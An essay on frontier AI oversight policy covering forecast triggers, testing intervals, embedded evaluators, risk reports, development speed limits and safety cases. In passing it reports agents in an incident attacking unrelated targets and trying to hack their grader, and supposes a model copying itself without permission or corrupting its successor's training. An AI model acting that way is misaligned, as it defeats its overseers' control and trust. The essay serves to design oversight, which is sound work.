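The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on the response. A classifier that engineers have built but not switched on doesn't block any legitimate requests. A pause in development is expensive from the first day, and a few unnecessary pauses could make companies and voters unwilling to accept another. A developer can therefore set a different forecast probability for each step, such as starting to build safeguards at 5%, switching them on at 20%, and halting development only at a much higher probability or after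 a worrying test result. Abaluck's proposal would be easier to defend if it included steps like these before the pause.

A harder objection to answer is that a probability is easier to dispute than a test result. Suppose one forecaster expects the crossing in 12 months and another in 15, both with a standard deviation of 4 months. The chance of being too late is 7% under the first forecast and 1% under the second, so a rule triggered at 5% would take effect only under the first. A company could also keep the 12-month estimate but claim a standard deviation of 3 months, which lowers the chance to 2%, and it would be hard to prove the company wrong.

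Tests leave room for dispute too. Anthropic, for example, couldn't establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold. But others can at least examine a test's results, while a company choosing its own forecast has a reason to prefer a late date with a narrow range.

Outside forecasters would reduce that conflict of interest. The company could decide in advance who they will be, what internal data they will see and how to combine their forecasts, then act on the combined forecast. It is hard to know whom to choose. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall in the 2022 tournament, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance more accurately than specialists did. A panel of both is a reasonable choice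 until there are more results to compare.

The forecasts should also be public and dated, with stated uncertainty, so that people can score them later. Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 included no such forecast.

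## Continuous monitoring in place of checkpoints

A developer that uses forecasts still has to test its models. It could test them often enough, or monitor them closely enough, to notice almost immediately when one reached the trigger. The table applies this to the faster worked example, where the indicator doubles every 3.5 months and a fourfold margin gives 7 months of warning.

| Longest gap between tests | Time to test and decide | Time to build safeguards | Total | Result |
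|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 13 months | 6 months late |
| 1 month | 1 month | 6 months | 8 months | 1 month late |
| None | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | Just in time |
| None | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 2 months late |
| None | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 month to spare |

Closing the gap between tests is very valuable here, but it leaves no spare time, so the safeguards will still be late if the developer takes three months to decide, as Anthropic arguably did about its acceleration threshold.

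### What developers can watch

| What someone watches | How often | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| An unfinished model's scores on automated tests | Weekly, for example | A full test, or a pause in training |
| The risks of a new model inside the company | Before staff start using it | Limits on internal use, or a delay |
| Released models with the latest tools | Every few months, and after a major new tool | New safeguards, or withdrawal |
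| Real use and incidents | All the time | A blocked account, an investigation or a new test |
| The company's own decisions and safeguards | All the time, by evaluators on site | A warning to the company or the public |

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and software can run the same short tests on every copy. This could catch a large jump partway through a training run, but frequent testing also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose a developer tests one skill every week, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year is

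1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 41%

With four skills, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88%. If the developer acts only on two alarms in a row, the chance of acting on a false alarm for one skill falls to about 0.5%, but the response to a real problem comes a week later. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a faulty question could cause the same false alarm every week.

Automated tests, however often they run, stop giving warning once new models always pass them, as the Astra models did on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Developers can keep adding harder tests, or use measures with no top score, such as how much inference a model needs to complete an attack, which can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%.

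Testing only the final model can miss dangers that arise inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A model with harmful goals might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor long before any customer used it. Apollo is preparing to offer embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

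Incidents can reveal behaviour that a capability score doesn't measure. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer can treat a small incident as an early warning, but it should decide beforehand which kinds of incident would lead it to restrict a model or stop its training.

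### Anthropic's risk reports

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report covers every publicly deployed model, and any internal model that Anthropic has found to pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

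Suppose Anthropic starts using a new model internally the day after a coverage date. If the reports are six months apart, the next one could appear almost seven months later. Anthropic therefore also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. It promises another when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

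At double the normal pace, effective compute grows about 1.4-fold in 30 days and ninefold in six months, so the 30-day rule could make a large difference. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be long after staff begin using the model. If the determination takes three months, the public may wait four months.

Outside review can take even longer. When the policy requires a review, Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. METR published its review of the August report 83 days after the report came out. At double the normal pace, effective compute would have grown about 2.7-fold in that time.

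The requirement for outside review also has a capability trigger. It applies when a report omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic declared in November that this threshold had been met, but it had earlier judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. It is therefore unclear whether the next report, due by mid-February 2027, must have an outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, can request a review even if none is required.

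Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts that regular reports count as continuous oversight, because a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Reports are more useful for checking a company's reasoning afterwards than for catching a sudden danger.

### Evaluators inside companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

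Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. It started giving a METR team this access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

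On-site evaluators don't have to wait for the next report, and they can question a slow decision while the company is still making it. It is less clear whether they can change that decision. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they can't, because METR has too few staff, social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He suggests that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

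METR's public criticism of Anthropic in November is good evidence that it will contradict the company despite their ties. METR's lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. It can publish a warning, subject to redactions, but can't order Anthropic to restrict a model. Public pressure may be enough to persuade Anthropic to adopt a safeguard that is easy to implement, but probably not one that would delay an important product.

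The arrangements are also new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

A company that picks its own evaluators might choose lenient ones. Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal would prevent this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Leicht warns that even independent evaluators may struggle if AI systems build their successors too quickly for people to follow the work.

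### Existing and proposed rules

According to the passage that METR quotes, companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to set, for each systemic risk, at least one risk tier that their model hasn't reached. A company therefore always has another threshold to watch for. The code also covers trigger points, lighter tests between full evaluations, and forecasts of when a model will reach a tier.

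California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, but the developer still chooses its own thresholds, so it could comply with a vague framework fairly easily. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also impose reporting duties.

A US executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review. Agencies are to develop classified benchmarks that determine which models are covered frontier models. Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). The review is another checkpoint, and it could come after a company has used the model internally for months.

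Anthropic's June proposal would require risk reports at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days. In November, Amodei called for companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wanted mandatory outside tests and a government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Linking assessments to training and internal use has an advantage over a fixed schedule, because companies that produce models more often would have to assess them more often.

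Much of what such laws depend on doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposal, which leaves the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors mostly for policymakers to develop. Amodei's proposal would need all three too.

### Limits on the pace of progress

Monitoring reduces the delay before a developer notices progress, while slower progress lengthens the warning time. A developer that needs 13 months and has a fourfold margin (two doublings) meets the timing condition only if the doubling time is at least 6.5 months. Time horizons now double every 3.6 months, so progress would have to slow to about 55% of its current speed. With continuous testing, the same developer would need a doubling time of only 3.5 months, which is close to the current pace.

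One way to slow progress is to act when it exceeds a certain rate, as Anthropic's acceleration threshold was meant to do. But the company measured the acceleration late and then took time to decide. A permanent limit doesn't depend on detecting an acceleration first, though someone still has to check that companies obey it.

Such limits gained support in July 2026 through *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of leading AI companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that 1,224 people signed it and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

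Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter wait as a sign of pressure on the company from competitors and investors.

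A simple model shows when waiting helps. Suppose research advances in proportion to the ability of the AI models doing it, so that its pace doubles every d months. If researchers may use only models that are at least w months old, the pace doubles every d′ months, where

d′ = d × 2^(w / d′)

| Doubling time of the pace without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait | With a 9-month wait |
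|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.9 months | 17.2 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.7 months | 7.2 months |

The wait has little effect if AI speeds up research slowly, but a much larger effect if AI speeds it up quickly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point about its suggested 9-month rule, and adds that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself may therefore find the rule easier to accept. People and extra computing power also drive progress, so the effects in practice would be smaller than in the table.

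Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a more detailed model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the longer delays assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many modest improvements.

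Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. More than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work.

Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he suspects the delay is slightly longer. But the postponement gives Anthropic six more weeks to protect this model, so it can help a company finish a safeguard on time even if it hardly slows AI progress.

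Other proposals limit the computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose audited disclosures and a cap, and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI by about a year. Leicht thinks companies could get around such limits fairly easily. For example, some computing for customers might produce data that helps train the next model. The AI Futures Project would ban such uses and have auditors check compliance.

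No company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories acknowledged this. Amodei wants US legislation but opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic observed in a statement that Quartz (2026) quotes.

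A domestic limit could still help with safeguards that take months to build. Security against the most capable states may take years to build, so the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland matters much more there.

### A safety argument for every system

Another proposal drops the capability trigger. From the start, a developer would have to maintain a convincing argument, often called a safety case, that each of its systems is safe. If outside assessors found the argument unconvincing, the developer would have to stop using the system or halt further development until it had answered their objections.

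The developer of a weak model could make a short argument for its safety by showing that it isn't capable of serious harm. As models improve, that argument fails and the developer has to rely on its safeguards instead. Capability still matters, but the developer has to show that the system is safe, so an ambiguous test result no longer allows it to continue.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable of serious harm, so assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval. He expects the assessors to approve dangerous models, which would make the companies look responsible. He also warns that waiting to slow down until a model is nearly dangerous is like driving towards a cliff and braking only at the edge.

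The timing objection is convincing if the argument covers only the release of a finished model. It is weaker if the developer must also justify its next training run and its security against theft, since assessors could then intervene earlier. The lack of a good method is a more serious problem, and requiring developers to make the argument continuously doesn't solve it.

In August the AI Futures Project, which also published Westover's essay, had described a system of outside risk assessment as its best guess at the ideal regime, if governments could run it competently. Unlike a fixed limit on computing power, it rewards companies for choosing safer designs and lets them move faster when the risk is low. The organisation suggested, for illustration, that regulators might allow each company about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies over 18 months,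 the total chance would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is enormous, but its example assumes 75% at full speed. The calculation also shows why a continuous duty needs a limit on total risk. Without one, assessors could approve every monthly report and still allow an unacceptable chance of disaster over the whole period.

### Whether flexible judgements are too easy to soften

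Continuous review lets a company change its conclusion whenever new evidence arrives. But without a fixed threshold, the company can also accept slightly more risk at each review without ever breaking a rule. Under Anthropic's July policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If a decision to continue depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

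Defenders of flexibility can reply that fixed rules were also easy to weaken, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all removed the testing intervals or margins in their first frameworks. Anthropic's risk reports at least make gradual changes easier to follow. They must explain noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in earlier reports, and discuss whether decisions to use new models internally between reports still look reasonable.

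This is a fair reply to the claim that fixed rules are always firmer, but a record of weaker safeguards doesn't prevent a company from weakening them. A fixed minimum would give more protection. For example, a developer could promise to run a full test at least every three months, let evaluators demand one sooner, and give up the right to lengthen the interval.

The same approach could limit the time a developer takes to decide. For example, if it hasn't resolved a serious warning within 30 days, the stronger safeguards would take effect automatically. If those safeguards weren't ready, internal use would stop. The developer could still argue that the warning was a false alarm, but it could no longer postpone these measures by leaving the question open.
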